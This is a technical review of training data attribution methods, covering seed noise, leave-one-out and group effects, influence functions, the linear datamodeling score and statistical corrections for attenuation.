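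The low p-values are also hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues infer from the average p-value of 0.025 on MNIST that almost every training image consistently influences every test image. But the average could be close to that even with no effects, if the batches on the two sides were unrelated.

### The search for low-noise pairs

Every experiment with a convolutional network produced some pairs with p-values below 0.05, but the transformer produced almost none. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for such low-noise pairs. This advice is reasonable, but even a valid test at the 5% level would flag about 6,750 of the 135,000 MNIST pairs by chance. A researcher would have to confirm the selected pairs on new seeds, because choosing pairs for their large effects in one set of runs exaggerates those effects.

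Influence functions, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos estimate the retraining effect with less compute. They correlated with LOO effects better on the low-noise pairs than on the full set, but still weakly.

For influence functions and Grad-Dot, pairs whose scores varied widely across models also tended to have widely varying LOO effects, even though the average scores did not correlate with the average LOO effects. This is encouraging because a researcher may be able to identify unreliable pairs by recomputing scores on several models trained on the full dataset, without retraining for each example.

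### Overlap between runs and a larger language model

*f-INE* measures consistency with the Jaccard index of the sets of examples that a method selects in different runs, averaged over all pairs of runs. The index is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either. It is stricter than the percentage overlap in K and Søgaard. For example, two sets of equal size that share half their members have a Jaccard index of one third.

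In one MNIST test, *f-INE* changed only the order in which a small network saw the first two images of one class. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK gave the first of these images a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. Across several seeds with shuffled data, all three methods had low overlap, while the paper's own method was mostly consistent.

That method starts from the hypothesis test described earlier, which measures a subset's influence by how easily runs trained with it can be told apart from runs trained without it. *f-INE* uses an example to show why an average effect may not be enough. Suppose removing one training point always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is the same, but someone who plans to train once might prefer the certain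 gain, while someone who will train many times and keep the best model would prefer the occasional large one. A full curve of the test's two error rates would preserve this difference. The single number μ, which the paper uses in practice, preserves it only if the outputs are close to normally distributed.

Running the test as defined would require retraining hundreds of models, so the algorithm uses a single training run instead. At successive checkpoints, it measures how well the gradient of a random batch aligns with the test example's gradient, with and without the chosen training example in the batch. It then measures how distinguishable the two sets of values are. This makes the method practical, but it substitutes batches from one run for independent retraining, and consistent scores don't show that the substitution is valid.

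The largest experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. The experimenters fine-tuned it with LoRA on about a thousand instructions plus 50 biased ones, designed to make the model negative about Joe Biden in one version and about abortion in the other. They repeated training with three seeds and compared their scores with those of LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. In the Biden version, the top-scoring fifth of the data contained over 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS.

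The scores also varied less between seeds. For each instruction, *f-INE* divided the standard deviation across seeds by the absolute value of the mean, and this ratio was on average 64% lower than for LESS. Three seeds give only a rough standard deviation, and the ratio favours any method whose scores stay away from zero. The *f-INE* algorithm pushes scores away from zero because it computes μ at many thresholds and keeps the value largest in magnitude. This choice may account for some of the 64% reduction, so comparing rankings across the three seeds would be more informative.

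*f-INE* defines influence for any subset of the data, but its experiments score single examples and do not measure whether group scores are more consistent.

### The case for averaging over runs

The response to this instability depends on which effect one wants to know. The effect of removing example z in one particular run, with seed ξ, is

f(D, ξ) − f(D∖{z}, ξ) = LOO(z) + u(z, ξ),

where u(z, ξ) is the part specific to that run and averages to zero over seeds. For single examples, the near-zero correlations in K and Søgaard suggest that u is usually much larger than the LOO effect. Whether u is noise to remove or part of the answer is a matter of dispute.

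Mlodozeniec and colleagues take the first view. They study the whole distribution of models that training can produce, and they describe LOO as noisy rather than broken, because the shift is so small that an experimenter needs many runs to detect it. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, using 500 seeds for the full dataset and 500 for each of four datasets with one example removed. In individual runs, predicted and actual outputs had almost no correlation. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 0.9.

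The demonstration is encouraging but very small. It used a single test input, and a correlation of 0.9 over four points would not be statistically significant at the 5% level. The predictions also came from unrolled differentiation, not influence functions. Unrolled differentiation follows the effect of down-weighting an example through every training step, which is more accurate but takes much more computation.

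Under assumptions that include shrinking learning rates and convergence to a local minimum, Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that unrolled differentiation converges to the influence-function formula, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat. One can then take the weights from an ordinary training run, add the influence-function shift and treat the result as an approximate draw from the models trained without the example. In a smaller network trained on the same concrete data, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. This indirectly supports their conference poster's claim that influence functions had underperformed at LOO because earlier work used too few samples. Too few samples may not explain the MNIST results, where averaging over 20 models left influence-function scores as inconsistent as before.

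They also argue against fixing the seed. Even with the same initialisation and shuffling, removing one example can shift later examples into different batches, and small differences can grow until training ends in another region of parameter space. Influence functions estimate small changes to the model's existing weights, so they would miss this larger change.

A pruning experiment supports this argument. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used influence functions to choose 5,000 of the 50,000 images to remove. They chose either a separate set for each model, based on that model's own scores, or one shared set, based on scores averaged over all ten. They then retrained the models with the original seeds. Both methods improved average test accuracy, but the shared set improved it more. If influence functions could predict what happens in a particular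 run, the separate sets should have done at least as well. The result suggests that the run-specific part of an influence score is mostly error, but it leaves open whether a better method could predict run-specific effects.

### The case for a single run

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) measures an example's influence within a single training run. Large language models are often trained on each document only once, and a document's effect can depend on when that happens. The paper defines the trajectory-specific leave-one-out (LOO) effect, an idea it credits to work from 2019, as the change in the final model's loss when an example is removed from the training step that used it, with the initialisation and all other batches unchanged. Because this effect is defined for a particular run, averaging over seeds removes part of what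 it is meant to measure.

Retraining from the chosen step for every example would be far too expensive, so Wang and colleagues approximate the effect on a test example q. For plain gradient descent, deleting z at step s changes the final loss by about

ηₛ ∇L(w_T, q)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁)] ∇L(wₛ, z).

Here w_T denotes the final weights, and ηₖ and Hₖ are the learning rate and the Hessian of the batch loss at step k. The right-hand gradient determines how z changed the weights at step s, and each bracketed factor accounts for the effect of one later step on that change. If later batches contain similar examples, the factors shrink the change, because the model would have learned much the same thing without z. Two copies of a document can therefore get different scores, whereas influence functions always give them the same score.

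On MNIST, with a small network and a fixed batch order, these estimates had a high rank correlation with the effects of actual retraining, while influence functions had a very weak one. This held whether the experimenters removed an example from only the last epoch or from all three. So run-specific effects can be predictable, at least over short training runs. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, and Wang and colleagues use it only as a proxy for Adam, the optimiser common in language-model training.

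They also applied the method to the language model Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Estimated influence was very high briefly at the start, then low for a long period, and then rose gradually towards the end. To test this pattern, they selected training batches by how well their gradients matched a validation set. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting throughout. Some of the apparent seed noise between runs with shuffled data may therefore be a regular effect of when each example appears in training.

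The right target depends on the purpose. Someone choosing data for a future model doesn't know its seed and needs the expected effect. Someone investigating why an existing model gave a particular answer may care only about the run that produced it, and *f-INE* acknowledges that some applications need run-specific scores. The choice of target also changes how to interpret a stability test. If the target includes u, a perfectly accurate method would give different scores in different runs, so low correlation between seeds would not be a fault in the method.

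For groups, the effect in one run and the average effect over runs can be much closer than for single examples. Seed noise does not grow with group size, so the two are similar when a coherent group's LOGO effect is well above that noise. Timing effects also tend to average out when a group's members are spread randomly through training, but they would remain for a source that appears in only one stage, such as a final batch of specially chosen documents.

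### Stability of examples and groups compared

The most direct way to test whether grouping helps is to measure how stable the scores are for single examples and for groups in the same experiment. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) does this for foundation models that make predictions from tables of data. These models learn from synthetic training tasks, which the paper groups by the recorded mechanism that generated them. It then compares the stability of scores for single tasks and whole mechanisms across different seeds and checkpoints.

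The last column is calculated from the published figures. It shows how much grouping would have multiplied the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance between units divided by the variance caused by noise), assuming that stability is a correlation between repeats.

| Method | Single tasks | Groups by mechanism | Implied gain in variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.8 times |
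| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.3 times |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1.5 times |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.1 times |

Group scores were more stable than single-example scores for all four methods, but the paper calls the improvement "modest rather than dramatic". It also notes that stable methods don't necessarily agree with each other, since influence functions and TracIn can each give reproducible results but identify different tasks as important.

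The theory predicts gains this small when the errors within a group are correlated. Under the earlier formula for large groups, a gain of 1.1 to 1.8 would mean that the errors are about 55% to 90% as correlated as the effects.

The single-task scores were already far more stable than the influence-function scores in K and Søgaard. Differences in models and data could explain this, as could the use of checkpoints. Checkpoints from one run share an initialisation and most of their training history, so their scores should agree more closely than scores from separate runs. A comparison using only independent seeds would measure more clearly how much grouping reduces seed noise.

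## Models retrained on random subsets and the linear datamodeling score

Two training runs can give nearly identical attribution scores that are both wrong, so researchers also check scores against retraining. The standard check is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK. The experimenter repeatedly leaves out a large random part of the training set, often half, retrains the model on the rest, and tests whether summed attribution scores predict the retrained models' outputs. This doesn't require measuring the effect of any single example.

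### How to compute an LDS

For one query, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, each containing the same share α of the N examples.
2. Train R models with different seeds on each subset S and average their outputs on the query. With enough seeds, this average approaches the expected output F(S).
3. Add up the attribution scores of all the examples in S. Call this sum G(S).
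4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the M sums and the M average outputs.

Researchers usually repeat this for many queries and report the average correlation. The number of retrained models varies a lot. *dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution, uses 50 models in its benchmarks, each trained on a different random half of the data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) also uses 50 random halves. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 random halves of a set of 1,617 digit images and trains 50 models with different seeds on each, for a total of 5,000 models per experimental setting.

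### Why a good LDS does not certify single scores

When the training set is CIFAR-10 and α is one half, each sum G(S) contains 25,000 scores. The LDS therefore already tests aggregated scores, although papers often cite it as evidence about individual ones. *FrED* (2026) goes too far in stating that a high correlation indicates that the scores correctly capture each training example's marginal contribution.

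If effects are additive, F(S) is a constant plus the sum of the true effects of the examples in S. The Pearson correlation between G(S) and F(S) over all subsets of a fixed size then equals the Pearson correlation between the scores and the true effects over all N training examples. (Moving from examples to subsets multiplies the covariance and both variances by the same factor, α(1 − α)N, which cancels.) An LDS can therefore measure the overall accuracy of per-example scores without any leave-one-out (LOO) experiments, but it can't show which scores are accurate. A Pearson correlation of 0.9 still leaves 19% of the variance in the true effects unexplained, and the errors could be concentrated in the examples a researcher cares about.

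The LDS also does not detect two kinds of systematic error. Multiplying every score by 0.7 changes no ranks, so damping that made all effects look 30% too small would not change the LDS. Adding 0.01 to every score raises every sum by the same amount, because all the subsets are the same size, so the LDS stays the same even if thousands of negative scores become positive.

### Seed noise in the retrained models

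Vary and colleagues analyse how randomness distorts the LDS. They write the output of one retrained model as

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ),

where ε is seed noise that averages to zero for each subset. Averaging over R runs leaves noise with variance σ²(ε)/R. If the attribution scores come from separately trained models, this noise is unrelated to G(S), so it doesn't change the covariance between predictions and outputs. It does increase the variance of the outputs, which shrinks the Pearson correlation:

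observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

Here λ is the noise-to-signal ratio, the variance of the seed noise divided by the variance of F(S) between subsets. (The damping constant in influence functions has the same symbol but is unrelated.) Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. Using more subsets does not reduce it, so with R fixed at one, the estimate would be very precise but still too low even if M were in the millions.

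Vary and colleagues estimated λ from three banks of retrained models, with each model trained on a random half of a dataset. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small image classifier from scratch on 300 halves with 40 seeds each. For QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, they fine-tuned the language model BERT on 400 halves with 20 seeds each. For WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they did the same with GPT-2 small. The last three columns of the table give the score a perfect attribution method would get, calculated by applying the attenuation formula to Vary and colleagues' median ratios.

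| Dataset | Median λ | Perfect method, 1 seed | Perfect method, 2 seeds | Perfect method, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The CIFAR-10 ratio is probably so much higher because those models started from random weights, while every BERT or GPT-2 run started from the same pretrained checkpoint. This would fit with what Nguyen and colleagues found, that initialisation adds more noise than batch composition. For WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues also reused seeds across all subsets and subtracted each seed's average effect, which removed some noise before they calculated λ.

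These differences make it risky to compare LDS values between datasets. With one seed per subset, a method whose true correlation is 0.5 would score about 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.46 on QNLI. Comparing two methods on the same retrained models is much safer, because attenuation shrinks both methods' correlations for a given query by the same factor.

Adding queries does not replace adding runs. The same retrained models supply the outputs for all the queries, so a run that happens to be unusually good at recognising ships will raise the margins of many ship photographs together. More queries reduce the random scatter in the average LDS, often by a lot, but they provide no new draws of seed noise and do not reduce the attenuation. If every query's correlation is about half its true value, the average over 2,000 queries will also be about half its true value.

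### Correcting for attenuation

With at least two seeds per subset, an experimenter can estimate the noise and subtract it. Vary and colleagues estimate σ²(ε) by calculating the variance between seeds within each subset and averaging it over the subsets. They subtract σ²(ε)/R from the variance of the average outputs between subsets to estimate the variance of F(S), and recompute the correlation with this smaller variance.

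Suppose that outputs averaged over two seeds per subset have a variance of 2.7 between subsets, and that the variance within subsets is 3.4. Averaging two seeds halves the within-subset variance to 1.7, so the estimated signal variance is 2.7 − 1.7 = 1.0. The correction multiplies the observed correlation by √(2.7/1.0), or about 1.64, so an observed 0.37 becomes 0.61.

The correction changes the best way to divide a fixed number of training runs, T, between seeds and subsets. Without it, using more seeds reduces attenuation but leaves fewer subsets for estimating the correlation. Vary and colleagues prove that the error bound for the best compromise shrinks like T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) for the corrected estimate. Halving the bound therefore takes eight times as many runs without the correction and four times as many with it.

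In the CIFAR-10 experiments, correcting with two seeds per subset left much less bias than averaging 20 seeds without a correction. Vary and colleagues also used two seeds to estimate the score that the usual five-seed procedure would have produced, including its attenuation, so that new results can be compared with published ones. Across the three datasets, this achieved the same accuracy with about two to five times fewer retrained models.

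The correction applies to Pearson correlations, but the LDS is a Spearman correlation. To convert between them, Vary and colleagues assume that the predictions and outputs are jointly normal. Under this assumption, a Pearson correlation r corresponds to a Spearman correlation of (6/π) arcsin(r/2), and the two never differ by more than about 0.02. The WikiText-2 data departed from normality the most, but the conversion was accurate to within 0.006 on average in all 220 settings they tested.

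Seed noise does not always explain a low LDS. On WikiText-2, influence functions averaged over ten models had a five-seed LDS of 0.464, and correcting for seed noise would raise this only to about 0.48. The rest of the shortfall must come from errors in the attribution scores or from training examples whose effects are not additive.

### When the correction fails

The correction divides by an estimate, so it becomes unstable when that estimate can be close to zero. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives a severe example. It studies two measures of how difficult a training image is: the size of the model's error early in training, and how much the probability of the correct class fluctuates between epochs. Li and Ni correlated the two measures within each of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, over about 500 images per class, using averages over two seeds.

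Spearman's correction divides such a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative.

Li and Ni prove that the correction can have infinite mean squared error even when the correlation and the reliabilities are estimated from separate seeds. This happens under mild conditions, even if both reliability estimates are positive, because a reliability estimate can be arbitrarily close to zero. The problem shrinks quickly as the sample grows or the reliability rises, so it matters mostly for small, noisy experiments.

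Their alternative first tests whether each reliability is significantly above zero. If either is not, the procedure reports the uncorrected correlation and notes that it made no correction. If both are, it divides by upper confidence bounds on the reliabilities to keep the correction cautious. In simulations with 50 units and a reliability of 0.2, the procedure made no correction 87% of the time and was about as accurate as never correcting. With 500 units, it made no correction only 12% of the time and reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

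In an LDS experiment, the units are training subsets, and the reliability of the retrained outputs is 1/(1 + λ/R). On CIFAR-10 with two seeds, this reliability is about 0.37, and 300 subsets are enough to estimate it well. A benchmark with 50 subsets and a higher noise ratio would be closer to the conditions in which the textbook correction failed.

Vary and colleagues' algorithm returns zero if the estimated signal variance is zero or negative. In their experiments, they also limit the corrected variance to no less than a quarter of the observed variance, so the correction can at most double a correlation. Returning zero seems worse than using Li and Ni's flag, because a reader could take a zero as evidence that the attribution method is useless, while the flag would show that the experiment was too noisy to tell.

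Neither correction works if the two measurements being correlated share noise. Li and Ni found that the errors in their two difficulty measures had a correlation of 0.28 when both measures came from the same training run, and positively correlated errors inflate the observed correlation. An LDS experiment should therefore compute attribution scores from different models than the ones it uses to check them.

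### Noise in the attribution scores

The predictions G(S) also depend on chance, because the scores come from particular trained models. Averaging scores over several models, known as an attribution ensemble, is a common remedy, and Vary and colleagues show how to predict its benefit. Let c be the variance of the noise in the summed scores between subsets, divided by the variance of their expected values. If the correlation with K models is known, the correlation with E models should be about

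correlation with K models × √[(1 + c/K) / (1 + c/E)].

The differences between two models' scores give an estimate of c, because the part the models share cancels. In a made-up case where c = 2 and one model gives a correlation of 0.30, averaging ten models would raise the correlation to about 0.47, and averaging more could not raise it above 0.52. The limit is below 1 because averaging does not remove systematic error or make effects additive.

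Forecasts based on two models were within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10, whose scores were so noisy that Vary and colleagues needed five models to estimate c reliably. A researcher can therefore determine from a few models whether a method's low score comes mostly from noise, which a larger ensemble would reduce, or from an error that would remain.

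The same ratio describes single scores, because summing scores over random subsets, like summing them over randomly formed groups, doesn't change their signal-to-noise ratio. With c = 2, the reliability of one model's scores is about 33%, both for single examples and for sums over random halves.

Training a separate model for each member of the ensemble takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of getting varied models with less training. The first uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a trained network, to produce many variants without further training. The second uses LoRA to make several lightweight fine-tuned versions of one model. On image classifiers and a model that generates piano music, these ensembles reduced training time by up to 80% with an LDS similar to that of fully independent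 ensembles.

Variants of one model share its initialisation and training history, so averaging over them can't remove noise from those sources. The savings suggest that much of the noise in a gradient-based score depends instead on the exact weights used to compute it. Deng and colleagues still train several independent models and make variants of each, which reduces both kinds of noise. Counting every variant as an independent model would make the formula's forecasts too optimistic.

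### Bias from using few subsets

Even without any seed noise, the Spearman correlation in a small sample of subsets is biased. Its expected value is

ρ + 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1),

where ρ is the correlation over all possible subsets and τ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Kendall's correlation is usually closer to zero than Spearman's, so the bias pulls the LDS towards zero. For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, ρ is 0.48 and τ is 0.33. The bias is then about −0.09 with four subsets and −0.009 with 50.

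A bias of 0.009 would hardly matter for one query, but after averaging over thousands of queries, bias is the main source of error in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Vary and colleagues. They remove it with a formula from 1948 that combines the sample versions of the two correlations:

[(M + 1)ρ̂ − 3τ̂] / (M − 2).

With this formula, 32 subsets estimated the LDS of TRAK on CIFAR-10 as accurately as 96 subsets did without it. Four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2%, measured against the score from all 300 subsets.

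The four-subset result required 160 training runs, because Vary and colleagues averaged each subset's outputs over 40 seeds. The result also refers to the average over 2,000 queries, and four points give almost no information about the correlation for any one query.

### The fraction of data removed

The signal in an LDS experiment depends on how much data the experimenter leaves out. If effects are additive and have variance τ² across examples (the symbol no longer refers to Kendall's correlation), removing a random share β of the N examples gives F(S) a variance of

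β(1 − β)Nτ².

This variance is largest when β is one half, where for CIFAR-10 it is 12,500 times the variance between single-example effects. The seed noise in each retrained model stays about the same, so λ rises quickly as the removed share gets smaller. The table extrapolates from the measured CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43, assuming that neither the per-example effects nor the seed noise changes with training-set size.

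| Share of CIFAR-10 removed | Implied λ | Perfect method, 1 seed | Perfect method, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 87 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| One image | about 43,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The measured LDS tends to rank attribution methods in the same order across a wide range of subset fractions, but every method's score drops sharply when each model is retrained with only one example removed.

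Removing half the data also has a disadvantage, because a model trained on half the examples may depend on each of them more than the full model does. Hong and colleagues describe choosing the fraction as a trade-off between signal and the computation needed for retraining. They chose one half and report that the uncertainty was noticeable for deep networks and early in training, even with 5,000 models.

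*RL-IF* (2026) uses smaller removals for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from records of its own actions and their results. Because the effect of a single record has an extremely low signal-to-noise ratio, the experimenters removed records in groups. For each of 100 random sets of 4,096 records, they retrained the model 32 times without that set. Retraining in this setting also has to generate new records, because a model trained on different data will act differently and later collect different experience.

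### Would a thousand leave-one-out runs be better?

Some people in online discussions of the LDS have proposed replacing it with direct measurement, by training perhaps a thousand models that each lack one example. Some small language models train in just over two minutes on eight graphics processors, so a thousand runs would take less than 40 hours. Each run would test the effect of removing one example from the full training set, without half-size datasets or any assumption about additivity.

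Single-example effects are too small for this to be practical. With λ at 43,000, a perfect attribution method would have a correlation of about 0.005 with one-run LOO experiments on CIFAR-10. A worthless method tested on a thousand examples would typically score between −0.03 and 0.03 by chance, so the scores would not distinguish the two methods.

Matching the seeds of the full and reduced runs would help, but probably not enough. If matched runs had a correlation of 0.99, the perfect method's expected score would rise to about 0.03, still no larger than the chance variation. On WikiText-2, a perfect method would score higher, about 0.05, even without matching, because the dataset has only 4,656 training passages and less seed noise.

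The earlier calculations for single effects showed that a thousand LOO runs would be exact only if each were averaged over a very large number of seeds. Correcting for attenuation wouldn't help, because the reliability of the measured effects would be about 0.00002, which is too low to distinguish from zero. The thousand runs would be more informative if each one removed many examples.

### Removing whole groups

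A researcher who wants scores for documents or sources can run an LDS experiment that keeps or removes whole groups of training examples. This is the right test for group totals, but it doesn't test how a method divides credit within a group.

For example, suppose four training examples form two groups, A = {a₁, a₂} and B = {b₁, b₂}. Their true effects are 4, 0, 1 and 1, and the effect of any subset is the sum of its members' effects. If each group is included or left out as a whole, the training set can contain neither group, only A, only B, or both, with total effects of 0, 4, 2 and 6. Any scores that sum to 4 in group A and 2 in group B predict these totals perfectly. The table shows the ordinary LDS for three such sets of scores, computed over the six possible pairs of examples.

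| Scores for a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ | LDS with whole groups | LDS with random pairs of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 1, 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 (credit shared equally in A) | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0, 4, 1, 1 (credit swapped in A) | 1 | −0.94 |

The third set of scores gives all of group A's credit to an example that had no effect. A perfect group-level LDS would not reveal this error, even with unlimited retraining and no seed noise. The error matters to someone searching an archive for the passage behind a false answer, because they need accurate scores for individual passages. The total is enough for deciding whether to license the whole archive.

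A high LDS on random subsets of examples is weak evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing a whole group. If a source contributes 500 documents, a random half of the training data will include about 250 of them, usually between about 228 and 272. No retrained model will have seen all 500 or none of them, so the experiment tests only small changes around the halfway point. If the documents are near-copies of each other, the model may behave almost identically with 230 or 270 of them and very differently with none.

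In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) included or left out whole groups of training examples. They fitted a linear datamodel with one weight per group and tested its predictions on unseen combinations of groups. For models fine-tuned on factual associations, it explained 57.9% of the variance in outcomes, which implies a Pearson correlation of at least 0.76 between predicted and actual outcomes. Allowing for interactions between groups raised the share to 66.8%.

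## Whether per-example scores add up to the effect of removing a group

Additivity can fail even without seed noise, and the failure is easy to isolate in convex models. The training loss of a convex model, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, has a single minimum, so every run that converges ends at the same parameters regardless of seed. One retraining therefore measures a group's LOGO effect exactly, and any gap between that effect and the summed scores is systematic error.

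### Summed influence scores in convex models

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) ran this test with logistic regression on five datasets of 1,800 to 55,000 training examples. The tasks included filtering spam, predicting hospital readmissions and recognising digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training set. Some groups were random. Others contained examples that shared a feature value, had similar features or gradients, or all had a strong influence on the same test example.

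The experimenters retrained the model without each group and measured the change in its raw prediction for a test example, its loss on that example, and its loss on the removed examples. Summed influence scores ranked the groups well. The sums had a Spearman correlation with the actual effects of between 0.89 and 0.99 in every plot.

The scores were much worse at predicting the size of an effect. They usually had the right sign but were too small, often by a lot, although they did not consistently underestimate the change for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. These sums would be good enough to tell which of two sources matters more, but not what share of a behaviour each accounts for.

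The wide range of group sizes may have raised the correlations. The largest groups had 100 times as many examples as the smallest, and larger groups tend to have both larger predicted effects and larger actual ones. Ranking groups of equal size would be a harder test.

### Why the sums are too small

Koh and colleagues explain the underestimation by comparing influence functions with a more accurate approximation, a single Newton step. Let g be the sum of the gradients of the examples in group G, H the Hessian of the full training loss, and H_G the part of H that comes from the group. (The loss here is a sum over examples, not an average.) Influence functions estimate that removing G shifts the parameters by

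H⁻¹g,

while the Newton step gives

(H − H_G)⁻¹g.

Removing a group stops its examples from affecting the parameters, which both formulas include through g. It also takes away the group's curvature, which makes the training loss flatter, so the parameters move further. Influence functions leave out this change in curvature. On most of the datasets, the Newton step, which includes it, came very close to the result of retraining, so the missing curvature accounts for most of the error in influence functions.

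*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) traces the accuracy of the Newton step to a 1981 observation about leave-one-out estimates in logistic regression. It also explains why researchers don't use the Newton step for every group. Each new group requires another matrix inversion, and the scores of single examples no longer add up to the group's score.

The effect of missing curvature is easiest to see for identical copies of one example. For a linear classifier's raw prediction, Koh and colleagues show that the Newton estimate equals the summed influence divided by 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. The value of c grows in proportion to the number of copies removed, and it is close to 1 when few other examples constrain the model in the same direction. The table gives an invented case with ten copies, where each copy has an influence of 0.1 and c is 0.09 for removing one copy.

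| Copies removed | Summed influence | Newton estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10 |

Influence functions underestimate the effect of removing one copy by only about 9%, so a researcher who checked them against LOO retraining would probably be satisfied. But they underestimate the effect of removing all ten copies by a factor of ten. More accurate single-example scores would hardly help, because even the exact LOO effects of the ten copies would add up to only 1.1.

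### When the ranking can fail

Underestimation does less harm if it affects every group about equally. Koh and colleagues therefore look for a cone constraint, under which each actual effect lies between the predicted effect and some constant C times that prediction. On a plot of predicted against actual effects, the points would then lie in a cone between two straight lines through the origin, and a narrow cone would guarantee that the predictions rank the groups well.

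They prove such a constraint, up to the error of the Newton step, in two special cases. For copies of a single example, C is 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of H without the penalty and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. For the loss on the removed examples themselves, the formula for C is similar but gives a larger value. A stronger penalty narrows the cone because it limits how far the model can move. The penalties in the experiments were weak, so the permitted cones were very wide. Even so, the measured effects stayed much closer to a single curve than the theory requires.

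Two counterexamples on synthetic data show that the ranking can fail. In the first, each removed group consists of copies of a single example, chosen so that c differs between groups. If group A has a summed influence of 1 and a c of 0.9, and group B has a summed influence of 2 and a c of 0.1, B ranks first by summed influence, but the Newton estimates are 10 for A and about 2.2 for B. The second uses groups of different examples. Removing their curvature can change the direction in which the parameters move as well as the distance, so a group's summed influence can be zero when its effect is large, or can have the wrong sign.

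The correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 therefore describe only the datasets and groups that Koh and colleagues tested. They don't establish why the correlations were so high on real data, or whether they would be as high for neural networks.

### Labelling functions and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues also studied two datasets with natural groups. In the first, the task was to predict from a text whether a chemical causes a disease. The training labels came from labelling functions, which are simple rules that each label some texts and skip the rest. Each group contained the texts that one rule had labelled.

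Summed influence ranked the rules almost exactly as retraining did, with a Spearman correlation of 1 to the precision reported. A rule's influence rose with the number of texts it labelled, but not with its accuracy. This is partly because each rule gives only one label, positive or negative. Removing a rule that labels many texts therefore changes the balance between the classes, which improves predictions for one class and worsens them for the other.

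The second dataset was MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs that the model must classify as agreeing, contradictory or neutral. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair, and the experimenters grouped the pairs by worker. The correlation between the predicted effects and those measured by retraining was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict the worker's influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, and retraining without them confirmed the direction of the predicted effect. Workers who helped the model in some genres harmed it in others.

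The theory of coherent groups could explain the difference. All the examples from one labelling function push the model towards the same class, so their effects add up as the group grows. A crowdworker's examples cover all three answers and several genres, so many of their effects may cancel. Group size is therefore a poor proxy for a group's effect unless the members share something the model responds to. The MultiNLI result also comes from a weak model, which answered only 50.4% of the test questions correctly.

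### Redundant and complementary data

K and Søgaard illustrate redundancy with a drawing of a classifier that separates two sets of points. One set includes two green triangles close together. Removing either triangle hardly moves the boundary between the classes, because the other holds it in place, but removing both changes it completely. K and Søgaard point out that this can happen in convex problems too.

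Complementary data cause the opposite error. Suppose one training document names a company's founder, another gives the founder's birthplace, and a user asks where the company's founder was born. If the model needs both documents to answer, removing either one makes the answer wrong. The table compares this case with a redundant pair, in which either document alone is enough. The output is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

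| Quantity | Redundant pair | Complementary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the first document | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing the second document | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two LOO effects | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of removing both (LOGO) | 1 | 1 |

The LOO effects still sum to 0 for k redundant documents, and they sum to k for k complementary ones. The LOGO effect is 1 in both cases.

These errors are systematic, so averaging over seeds does not remove them. With more training runs, the estimated sum for the redundant pair would converge to 0, which is wrong. Summing over a larger group doesn't help unless the errors from its redundant and complementary parts happen to cancel.

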